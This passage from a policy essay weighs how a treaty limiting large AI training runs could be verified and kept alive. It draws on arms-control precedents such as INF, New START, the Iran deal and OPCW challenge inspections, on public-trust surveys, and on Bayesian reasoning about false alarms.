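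Publishing results would help too, but more checking does not always produce more trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued this in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC lectures. British governments had covered hospitals, schools and universities with audits and targets, but she saw little sign that the public trusted them more. Staff learned to meet the targets instead of doing the job well, and constant checking suggested that they deserved suspicion. Publishing more information did not help people who had no way to judge it. O'Neill wanted people to trust only those who deserve it, which requires evidence they can assess.

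Her objection applies less to rival governments, because they have little trust that checking could damage, but it applies strongly to citizens. Inspectors can expect some false alarms even if nobody cheats. If a government published each one as it came in, its voters would keep hearing about suspected violations. It could do better by publishing the expected number of false alarms in advance and later explaining how inspectors resolved each one.

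### What people think about AI

The public is already more worried about AI than it was about most arms control subjects. The Associated Press and NORC found in October 2026 that most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed adults in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* and found that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, while a median of 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was 50% in the United States but only 16% in South Korea.

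Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. These are the medians across the 25 countries.

| Regulator | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

People elsewhere thus have the least trust in the two countries whose agreement matters most. This supports giving an international agency a visible role, though the European Union is only a rough stand-in for one. Americans were almost evenly divided on whether they trusted their own government with the task; 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats did. A Republican was president, so part of that gap probably reflected views of the president, and it could reverse after an election.

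In a 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, only 31% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% two years earlier. Many Americans would therefore be sceptical at first of a treaty that relied on companies' own reports, however good those reports were.

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and 76% wanted international laws. But an international law could be anything from a labelling rule to a ban on large training runs, and the question did not mention foreign inspectors or delayed medical advances. These answers resemble those of the 94% who valued New START just after learning what it was.

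Chinese opinion may differ. In Edelman's 2025 Trust Barometer, 72% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. People in a country with strict censorship may answer such questions cautiously. But if the figure is roughly right, the Chinese government faces less pressure from its citizens to slow down, and it would have to justify a treaty to them on other grounds, such as national security or equal status with the United States.

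### Accepting evidence that stays secret

Some of the evidence about compliance has to remain secret, because a rival that knew exactly what American satellites could see would know where to hide a data centre. The United States has therefore let a few elected representatives see the evidence on everyone else's behalf. In 1979 the Senate Intelligence Committee gave senators a full classified report on SALT II and published a short summary of its findings. It held 48 sessions on the INF Treaty. It also decided that any member who leaked secrets would lose his seat on the committee.

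Such a committee is most convincing when it includes the treaty's opponents. If a senator like Goldwater reads the evidence and concludes that the monitoring is adequate, a suspicious voter has reason to believe it. The opponents also need access to everything. Senator Jake Garn, who sat on the committee, complained of withheld evidence in a speech titled *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations* (1979). The committee's own finding was narrower but still serious. Under SALT I, evidence of possible violations was sometimes withheld for a time from executive branch officials who needed it, and Congress did not receive the intelligence on monitoring at all.

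Oversight can also fail when the overseers keep too much from the public. For years the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress knew that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public found out only in 2013, from the contractor Edward Snowden. Senator Ron Wyden, a committee member, had warned two years earlier that people would be "stunned and angry" to learn how the government was interpreting the law, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining why.

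Governments can publish some verification results so that people have less to take on faith. Under New START, the United States regularly published how many warheads each side had deployed, while the inspection reports stayed confidential. The agency verifying an AI treaty could publish how many data centres it had visited, what share of their chip-hours it had accounted for and how many questions remained open. It would not need to name the companies or describe its sensors. Independent researchers could check some of this with commercial satellite images, as university seismologists can check a government's claims about a nuclear test.

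### When monitoring compute becomes surveillance

A data centre may hold a political party's emails, a hospital's records and a journalist's notes, whereas missile inspectors never had to look at anything that belonged to ordinary people. Even without the files, a list of who rented which chips would reveal a good deal. Governments are already familiar with the idea of checking customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large AI training runs.

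A treaty on training runs needs much less than this. Its inspectors need to know only how many chip-hours a site used and whether a large block of them went to forbidden training. The cloud company can withhold its customers' names unless the totals don't add up, and then the inspectors can ask only about the unexplained block. Legislators could write these limits into the ratifying law, require a warrant before anyone opens a customer's files, and forbid police and tax authorities from using what the inspectors find. The last rule would be the hardest to keep, because other agencies will have good reasons to want data that has already been collected.

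An engineer interviewed by foreign inspectors might have to choose between lying and exposing an employer or, in China, the state. Employees should at least be able to bring a lawyer, refuse questions about their politics or private lives, and know who will see their answers.

For now, ordinary users are easy to exempt. A forbidden run of 5 million chip-hours would take a person with one chip about 570 years, and a university laboratory with 100 chips almost six years. But if better algorithms halved the computing needed every year, the same run would take fewer than 5,000 chip-hours after ten years. Somebody with eight chips could finish it in 25 days, and enforcing the ban would mean monitoring small businesses and private homes. A legislature could set a size floor when it ratifies the treaty, so that smaller users could not be monitored without a new vote. This would protect privacy but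 leave some dangerous training runs outside the treaty.

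## Handling a suspected violation

Inspectors will eventually report something suspicious, and the governments involved will have to decide how seriously to take it. A first report should usually change their views only slightly.

Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a rival is cheating. If the rival is cheating, a year of inspections has a 90% chance of raising an alarm. If it isn't, the chance is still 52%, the false-alarm figure for 73 visits. In 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve cheating, and 45 of those would produce an alarm. But 494 of the 950 honest cases would too. Only 45 of the 539 alarms would be genuine, so an alarm should raise the officials' estimate of the chance of cheating from 5% to about 8%.

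Now suppose that inspectors follow up every alarm, and that an honest country has only a 1% chance of still looking guilty at the end. If the follow-up clears none of the 45 cheats, nine or ten honest countries remain under suspicion with them, and the probability that a suspected country is cheating rises to about 83%.

Real follow-ups are rarely this good, because a cheater can use the delay to hide evidence. If half of the 45 cheaters succeeded in hiding it, a bad result would still raise the estimated chance of cheating to 70%, but a clean result would leave it at about 4%, hardly lower than before the alarm.

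Starting beliefs matter too. After the better follow-up, an official who initially put the chance of a violation at 1% would put it at 48%, while one who started at 30% would put it at 97%. They could reasonably disagree about what to do next, so a treaty also needs rules about who decides.

### From a private question to a penalty

Arms control treaties tend to deal with a suspected violation in the same order. One government privately asks another for an explanation, a joint commission discusses the matter, inspectors visit, somebody makes a finding, and governments respond. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out this process in unusual detail. Much of it depends on the Executive Council, which consists of 41 member states of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate.

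| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Private request for clarification | The two governments | 10 days to reply |
| Request through the council | Any member can insist on one | 24 hours to forward it, 10 days to reply |
| Study by experts | The council may ask the OPCW's head to appoint them | None |
| Special session of all members | The doubting government may request one | After 60 days, or sooner if urgent |
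| Challenge inspection | Any member can demand one, and three-quarters of the council can stop it | 12 hours to stop it |
| Finding | Inspectors report the facts, and the council judges compliance | None |
| Response | The council, or all members on its recommendation | None |

Private questions let a government explain itself or correct a mistake without public embarrassment. Technical staff could help judge the answer, but governments might ask fewer questions if each one went straight to an international agency.

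A deadline for replying doesn't guarantee a useful reply. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain sent Russia a request through the council on 5 March 2026. Russia replied on 13 March, within the deadline, and France wrote again in May. The request concerned the Russian opposition leader Aleksei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024. The five governments had concluded that he was poisoned with epibatidine. The Czech Republic (2026) pointed out to the council that this toxin is not known to occur naturally in Russia. Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’: Russia Rejects Navalny Poisoning Claims* reports that Russia also argued that epibatidine falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. This argument is weak because the treaty covers any toxic chemical used to kill.

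An accused government can use the same procedure against its accuser. After an earlier attempt to poison Navalny, in 2020, Russia demanded that Germany hand over its test results and samples within ten days, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*.

Joint commissions are well suited to clearing up technical misunderstandings. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both sides met in private. The Americans asked about some new Soviet silos, which turned out to be for launch control, not missiles. The Soviets complained about shelters placed over American missile silos during construction work, and the United States eventually made them smaller. The commission could settle such questions without a vote, but it had no power to overrule a side that lied.

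Under the chemical treaty, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory without the approval of experts or a majority of states. The council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members agree within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so a government with something to hide would need 31 others to vote to block the inspection.

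Experts and states share the task of deciding whether a violation occurred. Inspectors are better than states at judging what a sample contains and have less reason to favour an ally. But the states that would have to impose a penalty have a fair claim to decide whether a missing tonne of chemicals is a breach or bad bookkeeping.

A state accused of a violation may also be one of the judges. In November 2026 the council was examining allegations that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons, while Sudan held a seat on the council. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that Sudan will lose the seat in May 2027. Sudan had set up a national committee to investigate the allegations, which the United States rejected as a substitute for an OPCW investigation. In July, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026), Sudan said it was ready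 to cooperate with the OPCW.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, so that neither superpower could easily use them to defend its interior against missiles. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia.

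The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere. American officials failed to resolve the dispute in the Standing Consultative Commission, and President Reagan made the accusation public in 1984. Soviet officials replied with accusations about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let a group of American congressmen walk around the site, and the congressmen said the unfinished radar was not yet a violation. Construction stopped soon afterwards. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had broken the treaty.

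From the beginning, satellite pictures showed where the radar was and which way it faced. The argument lasted six years because the radar's legality also depended on its purpose, which the pictures could not show. That purpose was probably less sinister than many in Washington feared. Soviet planners seem to have chosen the site largely because building further north, on frozen ground, would have cost much more.

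The commission could not make Moscow admit the violation, and Moscow did so only under new leadership. But the United States had found the radar years before it could have worked, and the radar never became operational. Verification therefore passed Paul Nitze's test, which required detecting a violation in time to deny the violator any benefit.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence that fungal toxins were being used as weapons in Southeast Asia. The US government blamed the Soviet Union and its allies. Refugees, many of them Hmong from Laos, had described aircraft releasing a "yellow rain" that made people ill or killed them. The physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia in which an American laboratory had found toxins.

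Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues examined yellow spots from supposed attacks and found that they consisted mostly of digested pollen. Asian honeybees sometimes leave their nests in large numbers and defecate in flight, and Meselson's team was caught in one of these showers in Thailand in 1984. American and British military laboratories tested many more samples without confirming that the toxins were present. The US government never withdrew the accusation, and some researchers still believe that chemical attacks of some kind took place. Bee droppings explain the yellow spots much better than they explain all the reports of illness and death.

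United Nations experts could not enter Laos or Cambodia, so they interviewed refugees in Thailand. In 1982 they reported that they could neither prove nor dismiss the allegations.

Nobody had established the false-alarm rate, meaning how often an ordinary leaf from the same forests carried yellow spots or natural toxins, so nobody could tell how strongly a suspicious leaf pointed to an attack. Collecting leaves from places where no attack had been reported would have been an easy way to find out. Haig also went public before other laboratories had confirmed the result, which made it embarrassing to back down.

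Haig had good reason to suspect Moscow, which was then running an enormous secret biological weapons programme. But that programme was in Soviet laboratories and didn't make the leaves from Southeast Asia better evidence, since a government that is cheating may still be innocent of a particular charge.

### Douma

On the evening of 7 April 2018, a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, one of the last areas held by rebels. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) puts the toll at about 43 people killed and more than 500 injured. Syria and Russia said the attack was staged. A week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites.

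In March 2019 the inspectors reported reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Their mandate did not allow them to say who. A Russian veto had ended an earlier UN body that could assign blame, so OPCW members had voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to give their own organisation that power.

Two leaks then damaged confidence in the inspectors' report. An OPCW engineer argued in a paper leaked in May 2019 that the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air. Later that year WikiLeaks published an email in which another inspector complained that an edited version of an early report misrepresented the evidence. Russia used both leaks to attack the finding at the United Nations. An OPCW inquiry concluded in 2020 that the two men had broken confidentiality rules and had not known about much of the later work.

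In January 2023 a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders, killing 43 people the team had identified. This investigation was more thorough and tested whether the attack had been staged, so it deserves more weight than the leaked papers. But the OPCW could have avoided some of the damage by publishing the engineer's objections in 2019 with its reply. Experts often disagree during an investigation, and people who learn about it from a leak will suspect a cover-up.

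The fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 gave inspectors far better access. According to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), the inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions. The rights group SNHR reports that in June 2026 the new government added munitions, materials and sites to Syria's official declaration. This evidence supports the inspectors' old complaint that Assad's declaration was incomplete. It does not settle who was responsible at Douma, because chlorine is a common industrial chemical that Assad did not need to stockpile secretly.

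The response was slow and mild. In 2021, three years after Douma, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights over its repeated use of poison gas. Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) describes this as the first such punishment of any member. A few months before the suspension, al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020) criticized the treaty for lacking a real enforcement mechanism.

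The council restored the rights in July 2026 to reward the new government for cooperating. SNHR notes that the original conditions had not been fully met, because 19 of the 26 questions inspectors had raised were still open. Inspectors could count the open questions, but deciding that the new government deserved encouragement anyway was a political choice, rightly made by a vote of states.

### The inspection nobody requests

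Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, called the challenge inspection the most significant part of the chemical weapons treaty. Yet OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) says no member had requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997. No request has become public since the update in July 2025, despite the accusations against Russia and Sudan. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tougher action against Russia, complained in February that members had done no more than issue diplomatic statements, request clarification and sideline Russia within the organisation.

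One reason is that governments have found easier procedures. OPCW teams have worked on special missions in countries including Britain, Germany, Malaysia and Ukraine. A government that believes an attack took place on its own territory can invite them in. This doesn't help when the evidence is inside the suspect's territory and the suspect refuses entry.

A challenge inspection is also risky for the accuser. Suppose a government is 40% sure of a violation, and inspectors would find proof of a real violation half the time. The inspection then has a 20% chance of producing proof and an 80% chance of letting the accused announce that inspectors found nothing. After a clean result, there would still be a 25% chance that the accused was guilty, but the accuser would find it much harder to persuade anyone of the violation.

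The rules make it riskier to demand an inspection. The host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, which is plenty of time to move documents and clean equipment. Afterwards the council considers whether the accuser abused its rights, and if so, it can make the accuser pay some of the cost. The accused may also retaliate by demanding to inspect one of the accuser's military sites.

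The OPCW is not entirely ready either. By May 2025, 107 of its 193 members had not told it which radio frequencies its teams could use. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026.

A right of inspection that has gone unused for 29 years is probably a weak deterrent, though it may still prevent some violations because a cautious government can't be sure that nobody will ever use it. The short-notice visits under the INF Treaty were a more credible deterrent because each side had a yearly quota and could use it without accusing anybody. An AI treaty could set a similar quota and add challenge inspections for urgent cases.

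### Proof that a government cannot show

Another drawback of a challenge inspection is that the accuser must provide information to support its request. A government with a spy inside a rival's laboratory might be 90% sure of a violation, while everyone else, having seen only the first alarm, puts the probability at 8%. Showing its evidence could persuade the others, but it could also expose the spy.

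Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that this problem often stops states from revealing violations they would like to expose. The problem is worse for a government with a poor reputation for honesty, because it has to show more evidence to be believed. Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* makes this point about President Trump, given his record of misleading statements.

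Carnegie and Carson propose an international agency that can receive, analyse and act on secret evidence without publishing it. Using data on intelligence given to the IAEA, they found that states shared more after it became better at protecting secrets.

North Korea's case shows both the value and the limits of this arrangement. In 1992 the IAEA found that its measurements did not match North Korea's account of its plutonium. At a closed meeting in February 1993, the agency's board of governors saw secret American satellite photographs of suspected waste sites that North Korea had tried to disguise. The photographs persuaded the board to back the director-general's request for a special inspection. North Korea refused to admit the inspectors, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

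The photographs were more convincing because the IAEA had already found a discrepancy itself. An agency that depends entirely on tips will end up investigating the enemies of the countries with the best spies. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence carries risks for both spies and inspectors but considers it critical to effective verification.

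Some proven violations may also be better kept quiet. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicity can weaken a treaty by showing that cheating is more common than members thought and making other states feel more threatened. That is a reason to begin with private questions. But privacy also lets a powerful government overlook an ally's cheating, so at least the agency's own experts should see every unresolved case.

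A yearly quota of inspections would ease the disclosure problem, since no one would have to explain the choice of site. A government with a secret tip about one data centre could inspect it along with nine chosen at random. The rival might still guess which site was under suspicion, especially if inspectors searched it much harder than the others, but it would have less evidence.

### Ambiguous findings about AI

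An AI treaty should define a breach by things that inspectors can observe, to avoid a dispute like the one over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the United States and the Soviet Union argued about what the radar was for. Inspectors can check for "an undeclared training run of more than 5 million chip-hours", but a ban on "a training run intended to produce dangerous abilities" would start the same kind of argument about purpose.

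Refusing access or tampering with a meter could itself be a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could also presume that a party which refuses to cooperate is hiding something worse. Saddam Hussein refused to cooperate partly because he feared for his own safety, so it would be wiser to let a refusal trigger the next step in the procedure than to treat it as proof.

The treaty also has to say when a government is responsible for a company's violation. A government that discovers a company's hidden training run and reports it within days should face a much lighter penalty than one that ordered the run. Otherwise it would have good reason to help the company hide it.

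In an appendix, Baker and colleagues set out increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. Inspectors could first ask for clarification, then concentrate their checks on the suspicious site. Suppose a company has falsified only 5 of the 1,000 segments in its record of a training run. Rerunning 60 random segments gives inspectors a 27% chance of including a false one, and rerunning 500 raises that to 97%. Rerunning 500 would be too expensive to do everywhere but reasonable at one data centre, and the disruption would encourage companies to keep good records.

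If that failed, the two sides could allow more intrusive checks. A test that normally returns only yes or no could output more detail, though even a few kilobytes might reveal part of an algorithm. As a last resort, foreign inspectors could read the code themselves.

Requests for clarification and inspections take time. Suppose an alarm comes on day 30 of a forbidden 90-day run, and governments need the last 30 days to respond. Under the chemical treaty's deadlines, a private request could take until day 40 and a request through the council until day 52. Inspectors might not enter the site until day 57, three days before governments have to decide. An accuser could request an inspection immediately, but it would lose the chance to clear up an innocent mistake first. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of a draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It, cuts the time limit for replies from ten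 days to five. Its drafters thought even this might be too slow.

Baker and colleagues therefore include an emergency measure that would let the verifying party demand that some or all of the other side's AI chips be switched off during the investigation. This would stop a run in a declared data centre but not in a hidden one. It would also be expensive. If an hour on a chip is worth $2, closing a data centre with 10,000 chips for ten days costs $4.8 million, and closing 200 such centres costs $960 million. When the chance of cheating is only 8%, a pause at one site may be worth the price, but a national shutdown would be very hard to justify.

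Less disruptive measures might prevent most of the harm. Operators could divide the chips under suspicion into small, isolated groups that can still answer customers' questions but are impractical for training a large model. They would also have to preserve their logs and leave any unfinished model untouched until inspectors had examined the records.

A government might raise false alarms just to slow its rival down. To discourage this, a treaty could end each pause after ten days unless the follow-up had found evidence of a violation, and require the accuser to switch off as many chips as the accused during the pause. The second rule would hurt a country with few chips more than one with many, so negotiators might prefer to limit how many pauses each side can demand in a year.

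The last option on Baker and colleagues' list is a partial penalty, meant to stop a country from gaining a large advantage through many small, doubtful violations. If each violation brings 2 units of benefit and governments punish only proven cases, a country can gain 20 units from ten violations without being punished. A penalty of 3 units for every unexplained incident would make this unprofitable. But honest operators lose records too, so a sensible penalty would be something like extra inspections at the operator's expense. An honest company could afford these, and a cheat would have more reason to fear them.

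## Keeping acceptance alive for decades

A treaty can handle accusations well and still end because a government no longer wants it. Three closely verified nuclear agreements broke down between 2018 and 2026. Two older inspection systems, for civilian nuclear material and for chemicals, kept almost all their members over the same period. The agreements that ended are useful evidence about whether verification or politics failed.

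### The INF Treaty after the inspectors left

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, ten years after the two sides destroyed the last of their declared missiles, but the ban itself had no end date. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* notes that satellite surveillance continued, and either side could still call a meeting of the treaty's commission.

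Russia probably began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. The INF Treaty prohibited ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but it allowed tests at those ranges from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

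The United States began raising the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Coats describes five years of Russian denials, counter-accusations and questions about how the Americans knew. Russia did not admit that the missile existed until Washington published its Russian name, and then insisted that its range was legal. The treaty's commission made no progress when it met in November 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. An American general confirmed in March 2017 that Russia had deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. NATO records that all the allies agreed Russia had broken the treaty.

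Monitoring was slow, but it worked. Washington made its accusation more than two years before it confirmed the deployment, which would have been enough time to respond if it had a response that Moscow feared. Continued inspections might not have helped much, because the old rules covered only declared sites connected with the missiles of the 1980s.

The treaty had also stopped suiting either side. Russia had complained since the mid-2000s that it could not have missiles that neighbours such as China were building, and President Trump cited China's missiles as well as Russia's violation when he announced the American withdrawal. Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that a party becomes interested in cheating or withdrawing when the military balance shifts against it, and that the others may have to adjust the terms to keep it in the treaty. In 2007 the United States and Russia had invited every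 other country to join the ban, but China had little reason to accept because it would have had to scrap much of its missile force.

### The Iran deal

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted extra inspections in return for sanctions relief. In March 2018 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told its board that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments and that failure of the deal would be "a great loss for nuclear verification" (IAEA (2018)). President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May. The next day Amano again confirmed that Iran was complying. UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018) points out that Trump had not accused Iran of breaking the terms.

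Trump's decision to leave the Iran nuclear deal was political, and he objected mainly to its terms. Trump (2018), in *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, argued that "even if Iran fully complies" it could soon be on the verge of building a bomb, partly because some limits would expire after 10 to 15 years. He also complained that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. That was a real weakness, but unlimited access would not have changed the expiry dates or extended the deal to missiles and regional wars, which he also wanted it to cover.

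Inspections under the Iran nuclear deal could show the United States that Iran was complying, but they could not assure Iran that the United States would keep its own commitments. After the United States withdrew, Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them, and that many countries now doubt whether the United States is a trustworthy partner. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask what they would get for opening their data centres if the next American president could cancel the deal.

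### New START

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and stopped in March 2020, when both governments agreed to pause them because of Covid-19. By then, each side had carried out only two of that year's inspections, according to SIPRI.

From mid-2021, the two governments discussed restarting inspections but never agreed. When the United States gave notice of an inspection in August 2022, Russia barred it, claiming that the American plan created "unilateral advantages" for the United States. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia relied on a clause that lets a country temporarily exempt some facilities. By then Russia was at war in Ukraine and under Western sanctions. The US government found Russia in breach in January 2023, according to AP's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*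 (2023), and Russia suspended its participation the following month.

New START's limits on warheads and launchers lasted longer than its inspections. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) argued that the expectation of compliance was still shaping behaviour in January 2026. But the treaty permitted only one extension, of up to five years, and the two governments had used it in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to respect the main limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not answered when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

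*Life after New START* (2026) attributes the silence to a near consensus among American politicians and experts that the country needed a larger arsenal, mostly because of China's build-up. Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated", according to DW (2026). The charge of violation had some basis, since Russia had refused inspections the treaty required. But inspectors had not missed anything. The two governments had stopped allowing inspections, and by 2026 neither badly needed the treaty.

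Nothing has replaced New START. In August Kommersant reported that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject. In November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to a Russian state outlet (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). An AI treaty could avoid one of New START's mistakes by setting a restart date for every pause in inspections, so that a government that wanted to keep inspectors out would have to take responsibility for doing so.

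### How nuclear safeguards changed after Iraq

The IAEA's worst inspection failure led to stronger inspections. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. They had followed the rules, which required them to check the nuclear material that Iraq declared and gave them little chance of finding anything else.

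The IAEA's board began by using powers it already had. In 1992 it confirmed that the agency could request special inspections of undeclared sites. It also asked governments to provide the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each state can add to its existing one. A state that accepts it has to tell the agency about uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with only two hours'. They can also wipe walls and machinery for traces of uranium, which cling to surfaces and can reveal enrichment long after it has stopped.

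More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. They benefit because the agency can reduce routine inspections at a state's declared plants once it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear activity. But the protocol is voluntary, so the states that accept it most readily tend to be those with least to hide. Brazil has long declined it. Iran signed it in 2003 and applied it for two periods but never ratified it. Four Western powers were still demanding ratification in their September statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026).

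### Access in Iran in late 2026

IAEA inspectors have not entered the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. According to a confidential IAEA report seen by Reuters, the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

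Some access returned for a while, and by November 2025 inspectors had been back to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). By July the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, was saying that access depended on talks between Washington and Tehran (Sputnik, *IAEA's Access to Iranian Facilities Depends on US-Iran Talks*, 2026).

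Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the three months before the IAEA's board met in November. Iran has not accounted for its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. The Western powers complained that the IAEA had "lost continuity of knowledge" of this stock. Inspectors who return after such a gap cannot simply resume counting, because they don't know what happened while they were away.

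Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran still has a legal duty to admit inspectors, and it may well be hiding something. But a government whose declared sites have been bombed also has an obvious reason to fear telling the agency their current state and location when its attackers' allies sit on the agency's board. This is the transparency-security trade-off again, and other governments will have noticed it.

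A list of declared data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Perkovich mentions a possible precedent for protecting them. India and Pakistan, which have never negotiated limits on their nuclear weapons, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's declared civilian nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of them. An AI treaty could contain the same promise for declared data centres. Attacking one would then breach the treaty, though the promise would not stop a determined attacker.

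### How the chemical inspectorate kept its members

None of the OPCW's 193 members has ever left. The accusations against Syria and Russia divided them bitterly, but even the accused governments stayed. Egel and Vaynman point out that Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead to widespread violations, just as North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not start a rush for nuclear weapons.

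The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals are fairly easy to change. If the Executive Council recommends a technical change and no member objects within 90 days, it takes effect. If a member objects, the full membership decides. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia. The following year members added Novichok agents to the treaty's strictest list by consensus, adopting one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia.

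Chemical companies have continued to cooperate, partly because inspections are rare. In a normal year the OPCW conducts about 240 industrial inspections among several thousand eligible plants.

A system can also last because it requires so little of its members that they have no strong reason to leave. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 with no inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does far more, and in 2023 it finished verifying the destruction of all declared stockpiles. But its members have never requested a challenge inspection, and their reluctance to use its strongest power is part of the reason it has lasted.

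### What makes a system last

Several features might explain why some arrangements survived.

| Possible cause | Agreements that ended | Systems that lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Many parties | Mainly two in INF and New START; seven states and the EU in the Iran deal | Nearly every state |
| Benefits tied to membership | Sanctions relief for Iran, which Washington could cancel | Easier trade in nuclear technology and chemicals |
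| Routine contact | Until 2001 in INF and 2020 in New START; continuous in the Iran deal | Regular in most member states |
| Rules that can change | Procedures could change, but the main limits could not easily | Additional Protocol, chemical lists |
| Secure funding | No serious shortage | Frequent shortages |
| Support across parties | Strong for INF at first, weaker for New START, almost none for the Iran deal | Broad in most member states |

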